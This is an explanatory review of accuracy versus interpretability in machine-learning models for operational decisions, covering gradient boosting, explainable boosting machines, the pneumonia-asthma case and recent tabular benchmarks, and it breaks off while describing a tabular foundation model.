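# Accuracy and Interpretability in Machine-Learning Models for Operational Decisions

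## Predictive models in operational decisions

An operational decision is one that an organisation makes repeatedly as part of its routine work, such as whether to approve a loan, whether to admit a patient, or how much stock to send to a shop. Many organisations make these decisions with the help of a predictive model, which a computer fits to past cases and then uses to calculate a number for a new case, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Some models are simple enough for a person to read and check in full. Others, including many of the most accurate, are too large or complex for anyone to follow from input to output, and researchers call these black boxes. There is long-standing disagreement about how much accuracy an organisation gives up by insisting on a readable model, and about the value of adding an explanation to a black box afterwards.

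### From records to action

Maintenance of New York City's underground electricity network shows the stages of such a decision. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes a project she began working on in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in the city's manholes. The data were trouble tickets that dispatchers had typed and records of underground equipment dating back to the 1880s. Before any fitting, someone has to turn material like this into a table with one row per manhole, one column per input (such as the age of the cables or the number of past tickets) and a last column for the outcome, fire or no fire. An algorithm then fits a model to the rows. The fitted model gives every manhole a score, and a maintenance department can act on the scores, most simply by sending crews to the manholes with the highest scores.

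People can step in at several points. Engineers can read the model itself, as power engineers did in New York. Rudin's team used logistic regressions there, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve to produce a probability, and the engineers' comments helped the team find faults in the data and restate the problem. A supervisor can also check a single prediction by confirming that the inputs for that manhole are right, and can override the model's recommendation when they know of something missing from the data, such as a repair last week.

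### Gradient-boosted trees

Logistic regression has one weight per input. Many competing models for tabular business data consist of decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a number. A tree of depth 3 applies at most three tests to any case, so it has at most 2³ = 8 leaves and fits on a page.

Gradient boosting adds up many such trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Friedman (2001) set out the method in *Greedy Function Approximation*. The simplest version aims to minimize the squared error, which is the squared difference between outcome and prediction, averaged over all cases. An error of 100 therefore counts four times as much as an error of 50. The procedure is as follows, where yᵢ is the outcome of case i and xᵢ is its inputs.

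1. Take the mean outcome as the first guess for every case: F₀(x) = ȳ.
2. Compute each case's residual, the part of the outcome that the current model misses: rᵢ = yᵢ − Fₘ₋₁(xᵢ).
3. Fit a small tree hₘ to the residuals. Each leaf holds the average residual of the cases that land in it.
4. Shrink the tree's output by a learning rate η, a number above 0 and no greater than 1.
5. Add the result to the model, Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η·hₘ(x), and go back to step 2 until the model has the planned number of trees.

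Boston University's *Gradient Boosting Methods*, a set of course notes, works through an example of gradient boosting with three houses worth $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000. The model first predicts $300,000 for all three, which leaves residuals of −$100,000, $0 and +$100,000. The first tree reproduces those residuals, and the model adds half of each to its predictions because the learning rate is 0.5. The second tree reproduces the remaining residuals, and the model again adds half.

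| Stage | Small house | Medium house | Large house | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 300 | 300 | 300 | 6,667 |
| After tree 1 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 1,667 |
| After tree 2 | 225 | 300 | 375 | 417 |

With thousands of houses, a small tree cannot reproduce every residual, so the algorithm has to choose its tests. Friedman scores a candidate test by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (r̄₁ − r̄₂)², where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on either side and r̄₁ and r̄₂ are their average residuals. A test scores high if it separates cases with different errors and leaves plenty of cases on both sides. *XGBoost* (2016), the paper behind a widely used software package, adds a penalty for complexity, which discourages tests that improve the fit only slightly.

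The word "gradient" refers to the general form of step 2. For squared error, the residual is, up to a constant factor, the negative gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the prediction reduces the loss fastest. For another loss, the algorithm computes the negative gradient of that loss and fits the tree to it. The method handles yes-or-no outcomes this way. Johansson points out in *An intuitive explanation of gradient boosting* that the trees still output numbers, and that an S-shaped curve converts their sum into a probability.

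Lower learning rates require more trees but can reduce error. Friedman ran a simulation with 5,000 training cases, ten inputs and trees of 11 leaves, and measured error relative to the best constant guess. At a learning rate of 1, the best model had 15 trees and an error of 0.48. At 0.125, it had 146 trees and an error of 0.32, so error fell by a third while the total number of leaves rose from 165 to about 1,600. Lowering the rate to 0.03 took 855 trees and did not reduce error further. Friedman wrote that it was unclear why lower rates help so much.

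A model with 500 trees of depth 6 is ordinary. Each tree has up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so the model has up to 32,000. Each prediction takes up to 3,000 tests and adds the values of 500 leaves, one from each tree. The Boston University notes include a run on California house prices with only eight inputs and trees of depth 5. Accuracy was still rising slowly after more than 900 trees, when the model had over 30,000 possible leaves.

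A person could work out one prediction from a model made of many decision trees by hand, but the calculation would not show how the prediction would change if a borrower's income were slightly higher. Income may be tested in hundreds of trees, at different thresholds and after different earlier tests, so its effect depends on the borrower's other inputs. A model with 500 trees can still be easy to interpret if each tree has only one test, because the trees then add up to one curve per input (an additive model), which a person can draw and read.

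### Feed-forward neural networks

A feed-forward neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The units of the second layer do the same with the outputs of the first, and a final unit combines the second layer's outputs into the prediction. Without the nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum, no more flexible than a linear regression.

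Training a neural network starts from random weights. The algorithm computes the loss on some training cases, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. This changes the network's weights but keeps its structure fixed. Johansson contrasts this with boosting, which improves a model by adding new trees and leaving the existing ones unchanged.

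A modest network with 50 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 15,301 parameters, while a logistic regression on the same inputs has 51. The network's first hidden layer has 50 × 100 weights and 100 constants, or 5,100 parameters. The second has 100 × 100 weights and 100 constants, or 10,100, and the output unit has 101. Tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables so that they can predict on a new one without further training, have millions of parameters.

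The count is only part of the difficulty, since a weight in a hidden layer has no meaning by itself. It multiplies an unnamed mixture of all 50 inputs. The weights are also not unique. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) reports training a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data from different random starting weights and finding 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. Each gave a different picture of the relation between inputs and outcome.

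### Measures and definitions

Analysts measure accuracy on cases that were not used to fit the model, because a model with 32,000 leaves can come close to memorising its training rows. Squared error suits quantities such as demand or price. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model scores two manholes that later caught fire at 0.9 and 0.4, and three that did not at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The manhole that caught fire has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. This is fine for a department deciding where to send its crews first, but a lender can't use AUC to check whether borrowers with a score of 10% default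 one time in ten.

An interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can read and check. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no single definition can serve every field, but that in structured data (tables whose columns mean something) the number of elements is a useful guide, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Her main example is a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts none. That is the entire model, and a computer found it, by minimising

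(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, the list gains another rule only if that rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 factors that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would probably be interpretable if published. A boosted model is unreadable even when all its numbers are disclosed, and "black box" here means a model of that kind.

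A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's predictions but is separate from the model itself. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, while a local one concerns a single prediction. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with a global analysis to find the dominant inputs and check that the overall trends are plausible, then using local explanations for failures and odd cases. Local explanations include feature attributions, which give each input a share of the prediction (Shapley values are the best-known kind), and counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to the input that would have altered the outcome.

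Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that no explanation can be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model redundant. She adds that if an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, a user cannot tell whether a given case is among the other 10%.

An explanation can match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. Criminal history and age correlate with race in American arrest data, so a rule that mentions race could reproduce many predictions of a model that never uses it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. It is hard to determine whether COMPAS does depend on race while its formula remains secret.

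### Who wants to understand the model

*XAI in the Financial Sector*, a white paper on explainable AI from HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht, calls for explanations that give each stakeholder, inside or outside the organisation, the level of understanding they need, which varies considerably between stakeholders.

Developers use explanations to find faults in a model. Rudin cites a hospital case in which Zech and colleagues noticed that their network was picking up the word "portable" on x-ray images, which described the equipment rather than the patient's illness. Finding an error like that requires examining the model and the data together, and it can take many rounds. Debugging may be the most common use of explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues in which organisations often used them only internally, for troubleshooting.

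A decision-maker, such as a judge or a loan officer, has one case to decide and often knows things that the database lacks. They most need to know which information the model already uses. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are instructed to combine it with the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this omission. A judge who assumed that the score already covered the charge would give the charge too little weight. A readable model would prevent this mistake by showing that the charge was left out.

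A person affected by a decision wants to know whether the facts behind it are right and what would change it. Both are harder to work out when a model has more inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that a black box gives no guidance on how to weigh circumstances outside the data.

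Regulators have to judge a model across everyone it affects, and they need an explanation that is accurate as well as persuasive. Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model to satisfy the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A company could then comply with an explanation that misdescribed its own model.

### Breiman's thesis and Rudin's

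Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, thought that readable models generally did not predict as well as the best alternatives. In prediction, he wrote in 2001, accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability. He had once shown a large tree of court delays to a gathering of Colorado judges, and afterwards heard one remark that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which take a vote among many trees that each contain some randomness, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

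His evidence was a comparison of a random forest with a single decision tree on ten datasets. The forest had the lower error on all ten, but the margins varied widely: 3.4% against 12.4% for letter recognition, 2.9% against 5.9% for breast cancer, and 24.2% against 25.3% for diabetes.

Breiman advised going for accuracy first and then trying to find out why the model works. He described the goal as "not interpretability, but accurate information". A simple model can give a clear but wrong picture. In data on 155 hepatitis patients, for example, the coefficients of a logistic regression suggested that two of the 19 inputs were the most important, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, compared with 17.4% for all 19.

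Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the lowest while differing in which inputs appear to matter.

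Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. People who quote this claim tend to omit that it concerns structured data with meaningful features and does not rule out a trade-off in some cases. In the New York project, she reports, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the models and then correcting the data brought significant improvements. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset does not measure those improvements. In her work on applications in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed a black box.

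Rudin's 2025 essay uses Breiman's own Rashomon effect to argue against him. Where outcomes are noisy, so that cases with identical inputs can end differently, complex models fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts therefore choose from a smaller range of simpler models, and a larger share of the models in that range perform about equally well. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones closely. A large set of good models should therefore contain some simple ones. The argument depends on both the noise and the close approximation, and Rudin accepts that it does not apply to images and language, where enormous networks dominate and outcomes are not noisy in this way, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

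Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "simple" model. By Rudin's reading, Breiman meant linear models and the trees produced by CART, a 1984 algorithm he helped create. CART builds a tree using rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and trees that a modern computer has optimised as a whole. Breiman's ten comparisons do not cover those models. But finding them can be computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that many organisations lack analysts trained to build them. Benchmarks are needed to measure the accuracy gap between simple and complex models on ordinary business tables.

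Her two proposals for regulation follow from the thesis. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

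### A framework from operational research

Operational research applies mathematical models to the planning and running of organisations. *Explainable AI for operational research* (De Bock, Coussement and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for the discipline with three requirements: performance, attributable and responsible analytics. Roughly, these concern how well a method does its job, whether people can trace a result back to its grounds, and whether the method's use is ethically and socially acceptable. An accompanying editorial by De Bock and colleagues, *Explainable Analytics for Operational Research*, defines the field as the search for insights that are "simultaneously performant, attributable, and responsible" and that help to solve problems and improve decisions. The framework sets out what a method ought to achieve but does not address how often one method can meet all three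 requirements. By this standard, a stock-allocation model falls short if it forecasts demand well but produces quantities that planners cannot explain, or if planners can follow it but it leaves shelves empty.

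## Hospital admission for pneumonia

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia has to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home with antibiotics. Home care is far cheaper and usually more comfortable, but a patient who gets worse at home may die. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tested whether predictive models could identify patients who would be safe at home.

### The models of the 1990s

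*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia. All had been inpatients at one of 78 American hospitals in 1987 or 1988, and about 11% died. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and x-ray findings. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, sets of if-then rules and a neural network with about 600 weights.

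The main measure was the death rate among the patients a model rated safest. When each model selected about 30% of patients as the safest, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. When the models selected between 10% and 60% of patients, the error rates of all eight were within one percentage point of each other.

A second dataset showed a larger gap in accuracy, but most of it seems to come from a fault in one logistic regression rather than from the use of a readable model. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, to predict death, severe complications or emergency intensive care. An average of ten neural networks had an AUC of 0.863, against 0.774 for logistic regression. A set of 35 rules reached 0.851, which was not significantly lower than the neural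 networks. The logistic regression had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases and fell to 0.774 only when the team used all 1,601. The team suggests that the method of selecting its inputs may have caused the drop.

### The asthma rule

The neural network was a strong candidate for the clinical trial the researchers hoped to run. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that a rule-learning program then produced from the same data the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospital staff treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This care was so effective that they died less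 often than other pneumonia patients.

The asthma patients had a low death rate when they received fast, intensive care. If a hospital used this rate to decide whom to send home, it could take away the care that had kept the rate low. The doctors' explanation is plausible, but Caruana gives no figures on how quickly asthma patients received care or how many went to intensive care.

The 1987–88 records covered only inpatients, so they could not show what happens to asthma patients at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), which tested rule learning on the same records. To use the predictions for admissions, researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which is clearly untrue for asthma patients.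 Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would show how they fare in each setting, but Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that this would be unethical because it would leave some severely ill people at home.

Including outpatients did not remove the problem. In the 2005 study, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, of whom five (1.8%) had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 patients the network would have sent home had received hospital care, and nobody knows how they would have fared without it.

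The team chose logistic regression over the neural network for use on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that they knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but were more worried about similar problems that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

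### Additive models on the same data

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues reused the data on the 14,199 patients, with the same 46 inputs and the same split into training and test cases. They fitted additive models, with and without terms that combine two inputs.

| Model | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| Additive, with two-input terms | 0.858 |
| Additive, single-input curves only | 0.854 |
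| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The differences are small. Among 1,000 pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, the best model would rank about 14 more pairs correctly than logistic regression. Some of that advantage came from how the models handled continuous inputs. The logistic regression used ranges defined by medical experts, such as ages 55 to 63, and the additive model lost about 0.01 of AUC when the researchers gave it the same ranges. The comparison omits the neural network, although Caruana says the additive model was as accurate as the best networks of the 1990s.

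Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, later repeated the comparison over five random divisions of the data. Additive models again did at least as well as random forests and boosted trees of depth 3. On this problem, then, a readable model cost no measurable accuracy, though newer benchmarks cover many more datasets. The additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

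Here E[y] is the probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, which an analyst can draw as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means higher risk than the baseline and a negative value means lower risk.

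### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a fast implementation of this method, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released with *InterpretML*, a free software package. It uses gradient boosting, but each tree in the first stage may test only one input. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, a 2021 paper on a privacy-preserving version, and *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describe the procedure:

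1. Divide the range of each input into bins.
2. Take one boosting step with a shallow tree that tests only the first input, and add the shrunken output to that input's curve.
3. Do the same with the second input, then the third, and so on to the last.
4. Go back to the first input and repeat the cycle many times.
5. Add up all the trees for each input, which gives one value per bin. These values are the curve.

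Ordinary boosting chooses whichever input reduces the error most at each step, so a strong input can absorb the effect of a weaker one that is correlated with it. Taking the inputs in turn fits each one to the residuals in every cycle, and with a low learning rate the order hardly matters. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend a rate of 0.01 and 5,000 cycles. With 46 inputs, a single run produces 230,000 trees, which are combined into 46 curves that a person can read.

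The algorithm then searches the remaining residuals for patterns that two inputs could explain together, ranks all the pairs, and adds the best. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data form 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests each choice on held-out training cases, and kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms. One pair was age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. The researchers also refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the variation to draw error bars around the curves.

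### One patient's score

The example patient is an 82-year-old with asthma and a temperature above 41.5 °C, whose other terms add up to zero. The age and temperature values below come from Caruana and colleagues, who put the effect of such a fever at one point or more. The asthma value is invented for illustration, and the baseline is rounded to a 10% risk.

| Term | Contribution | Running total | Probability of death |
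|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10.0% |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | −2.00 | 11.9% |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | −1.00 | 26.9% |
| Asthma | −0.30 | −1.30 | 21.4% |

The last column is calculated as p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)). A doctor can see that asthma reduced the prediction, and an analyst can correct the asthma term without retraining the model. Setting it to zero gives a prediction of 26.9%, and setting it to +0.30 gives 33.2%.

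This patient would probably be admitted with or without the asthma term. The term matters more for someone near the cut-off. A patient with a total of −3.00 before the asthma term has a risk of 4.7%, and the term lowers it to 3.6%. If the hospital sent home everyone below 4%, it would send this second patient home because of their asthma.

### Did readability make the model safe?

Reading the curves revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not recognised either pattern, even though it had worked with rules and logistic regression, both of which people can read. Readability helps only if someone looks at the right term and finds it odd. The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted what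 doctors believed, but reviewers could easily miss a curve that treatment had distorted in a less surprising way.

Larger models are harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. They could explain a single patient's score by showing the terms that contributed most to it. This helps the doctor treating that patient, but it is not a practical way to search thousands of curves for another problem like the one with asthma.

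More fundamentally, the curves show associations. Deciding whether to admit a patient requires comparing their risk in hospital with their risk at home, but the pneumonia model estimates only the risk under whatever care similar patients received. An expert can redraw the asthma term, but the data cannot show how high it should be. Test accuracy cannot settle this either, because the test patients with asthma received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a safer model could have a lower AUC.

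Correlated inputs also make the curves harder to interpret. Suppose two inputs are always equal and together add 0.4 to the score. The model could assign 0.4 to one and nothing to the other, 0.2 to each, or 0.6 to one and −0.2 to the other. The predictions would be the same, but the curves would differ. Real inputs are rarely exact copies, but many overlap. For example, one of the 46 pneumonia inputs is the patient's number of existing diseases, which includes asthma. Removing the asthma term could therefore leave part of the pattern in another curve.

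Different algorithms can also produce different curves from the same data. Chang and colleagues, who included Caruana, compared additive algorithms on ten datasets and found that the best had nearly equal accuracy. On the data behind the COMPAS dispute, three of them had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. One of these, a variant of the EBM that picks the most useful input at each step, showed almost no effect of race. Another, which used splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces), showed a strong effect. Someone who examined only one of these models could confidently draw the wrong conclusion about race.

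Chang and colleagues tested which curves to trust by simulating outcomes from models with known curves and measuring how closely each algorithm recovered them. They scaled the results from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best, and compared each algorithm's lowest score across five kinds of simulated outcome. On the pneumonia inputs, the lowest score was 40 for the EBM and 4 for splines, although their AUCs on the real outcomes were 0.853 and 0.852. Another additive method, built from boosted trees with one test each, had a lowest score of 60. The researchers concluded that tree-based additive models were the most trustworthy overall, although these models sometimes produced sudden jumps where the true curve was smooth.

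Caruana replies to such worries that a black box trained on the same records probably contains the same patterns, but nobody can see them. He also argues that the asthma pattern is not wrong in itself. An insurer estimating how many patients will die under current care should use it, while a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. He advises keeping troublesome inputs in the data and editing the fitted model, because if analysts delete an input before training, correlated inputs can take over its effect and make the problem harder to find.

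This is a good argument for choosing the additive model over an equally accurate black box. It does not establish that sending patients home on the edited model's advice would be safe, which requires evidence from practice. Cooper and colleagues (2005) cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Such a trial can test the decisions doctors make with a model, including their overrides, even if nobody can read the model.

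### Editing and checking curves

Recent work has made editing more systematic. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) covers the sideways movement of ground in earthquakes. It adjusts the learned curves in two stages to fit physical knowledge, without retraining the whole model, and only for inputs whose physics is well understood. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) applies EBMs to satellite images of storm clouds. Editing part of a curve in this application changes which conditions count as a detection. Linear regression does not allow this kind of local correction.

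Other researchers doubt that free-form curves are readable enough. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that an expert may be unable to justify an EBM's explanations even though the model is transparent. *BAM* (2026) restricts each curve or surface to a compact formula, on the grounds that unrestricted shapes can be difficult to interpret on their own. However, a simple formula may smooth out a real jump in risk.

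*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) addresses the uncertainty in the curves. In each round, one version of its algorithm picks an input at random, fits a tree to a random subset of the cases, and averages the tree into the curve instead of adding it. This is meant to support formal statistical inference, which could help an analyst judge whether a bump, such as the rise in pneumonia risk at age 67, is more than chance. For asthma, a narrow margin of error would only confirm that the pattern was real in the records, as the doctors had already suspected.

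## Benchmark comparisons across many datasets

On the pneumonia records, an additive model predicted as well as the black-box models. A single dataset cannot show how common that is, so researchers use benchmarks, which run many models on many datasets under the same rules. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, who found more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. Additive models and boosted trees have both improved since Hand's work, and two recent studies of them appear to reach opposite conclusions.

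### Two studies that seem to disagree

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tested many settings for each model with cross-validation, for a total of 68,500 runs. They found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data, and called it a misconception that only black boxes can be highly accurate.

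Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, ran 16 models on 51 datasets and found a clear gap. They started with 1,053 datasets from earlier research and removed duplicates, artificial data, tables with fewer than 500 training rows, and data that did not come from a real prediction task. The remaining datasets include data on credit-card default, customer churn, company bankruptcy and home-equity lending. The additive model in the study was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns its curves by boosting on one input at a time.

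The researchers scored most models in three versions. The default version uses the settings that come with the software. For the tuned version, they tried up to 200 random settings and kept the one that did best in cross-validation. The ensembled version is a weighted average of several tuned models. LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are software packages for gradient-boosted trees.

| Model | Elo, default | Elo, tuned | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Error gap, default | Error gap, tuned and ensembled |
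|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 9.0% | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 16.0% | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 21.0% | 14.9% |

Elo ratings come from chess. The researchers compare pairs of models on each dataset, count the model with the lower error as the winner, and fit ratings R so that the formula below matches the results as closely as possible.

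P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The default random forest's rating is fixed at 1000, since only differences between ratings matter. The best version of LightGBM is rated 240 points above the best EBM, so it should win about four comparisons in five (1/(1 + 10^(−0.6)) = 0.80). With default settings, the difference is four points, and the higher-rated model's chance of winning is 50.6%.

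An Elo rating contains no information about margins. Winning by an AUC of 0.851 to 0.850 counts as much as winning by 0.95 to 0.75. For the size of the difference, Erickson and colleagues report what they call improvability, the "error gap" in the table:

error gap = (model's error − best model's error) / model's error.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. A gap of 14.4% means that the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's, averaged over all datasets. If the best method's error is 100, the EBM's is about 117 and LightGBM's about 109, so the EBM's error is roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's. This figure is approximate because it is calculated from averages of percentages. Where LightGBM has an AUC of 0.850, the EBM would have about 0.839. Among 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who repaid, the EBM would rank about 11 fewer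 pairs correctly than LightGBM.

The near-tie with LightGBM at default settings is less favourable to the EBM than it looks. The two models win equally often, but the EBM's error gap is larger, so it must lose by more when it loses. LightGBM's defaults are also unusually weak. Default CatBoost scores 1432, well above a tuned and ensembled EBM. The EBM also had a small advantage because its training did not stop at the one-hour limit applied to other models.

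The EBM compares better with the random forest, a black box that Breiman gave an A+ for prediction in 2001. An EBM with default settings scores about the same as a tuned and ensembled random forest. Readable models are now more accurate than random forests, but newer black boxes are more accurate still.

### How both findings can be true

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "strict", since a strict trade-off would mean that the readable model always loses. If LightGBM wins 80% of comparisons, the EBM still wins on about ten of the 51 datasets, which refutes a strict trade-off but is compatible with a clear average gap. Kruschel and colleagues were responding to the assumption that high accuracy requires a black box, and an AUC of 0.839 against 0.850 supports their response.

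Ensembling explains little of the difference between the studies. Without it, the tuned EBM is still 214 points behind the tuned LightGBM. Almost all of this gap comes from tuning, which raises LightGBM by 244 points and the EBM by only 34. But Kruschel and colleagues also tuned their models, so the choice of datasets probably matters too. Erickson and colleagues found that most datasets in earlier benchmarks failed their criteria. Of the 196 in one well-known comparison of neural networks and boosted trees, only 13 passed.

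In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) examined whether an organisation could predict from its data which readable model would perform best. They ran nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical outcomes, such as demand or price, EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a compact formula) consistently performed best, and measurable properties of a dataset helped to predict which method would win. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default or readmission, they found no stable ranking, and the same properties did little to predict the best method. Methods that search for very small models also took much longer to train.

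A lender therefore has to try several readable models. Billa and colleagues included no boosted trees or large neural networks, so their results don't show how much less accurate the best readable model is than those. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, moving to an additive model and then to something more complex, and measuring the gain at each step.

In *Comparison of Generalised Additive Models and Neural Networks in Applications* (October 2025), Doohan, Kook and Burke systematically reviewed 143 papers of published applications, covering 430 datasets. Neither type of model was consistently better on the most common accuracy measures, though neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets with more inputs. This is weaker evidence than a benchmark, because the researchers in each study chose their own data and may have put more effort into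 one model than the other. The review also provides little evidence about the newest neural networks, which work differently.

### Pretrained networks take the lead

A tabular foundation model is a pretrained neural network that takes a whole table of past cases together with the new cases to predict. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one from the German company Prior Labs. It trains only on artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, uses it to generate values, and picks some of the variables as inputs and one as the outcome. After training on enough of these tables, the neural network can predict the outcome column of a real one.

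To predict a yes-or-no outcome, TabPFN-3 goes through these steps:

1. It turns each value into a vector that reflects how the value compares with the rest of its column.
2. It compresses each row into a single vector, so that every past borrower becomes one list of numbers.
3. It repeatedly updates the vectors of past cases by comparing them with one another, and the vector of the new case by comparing it with the past cases.
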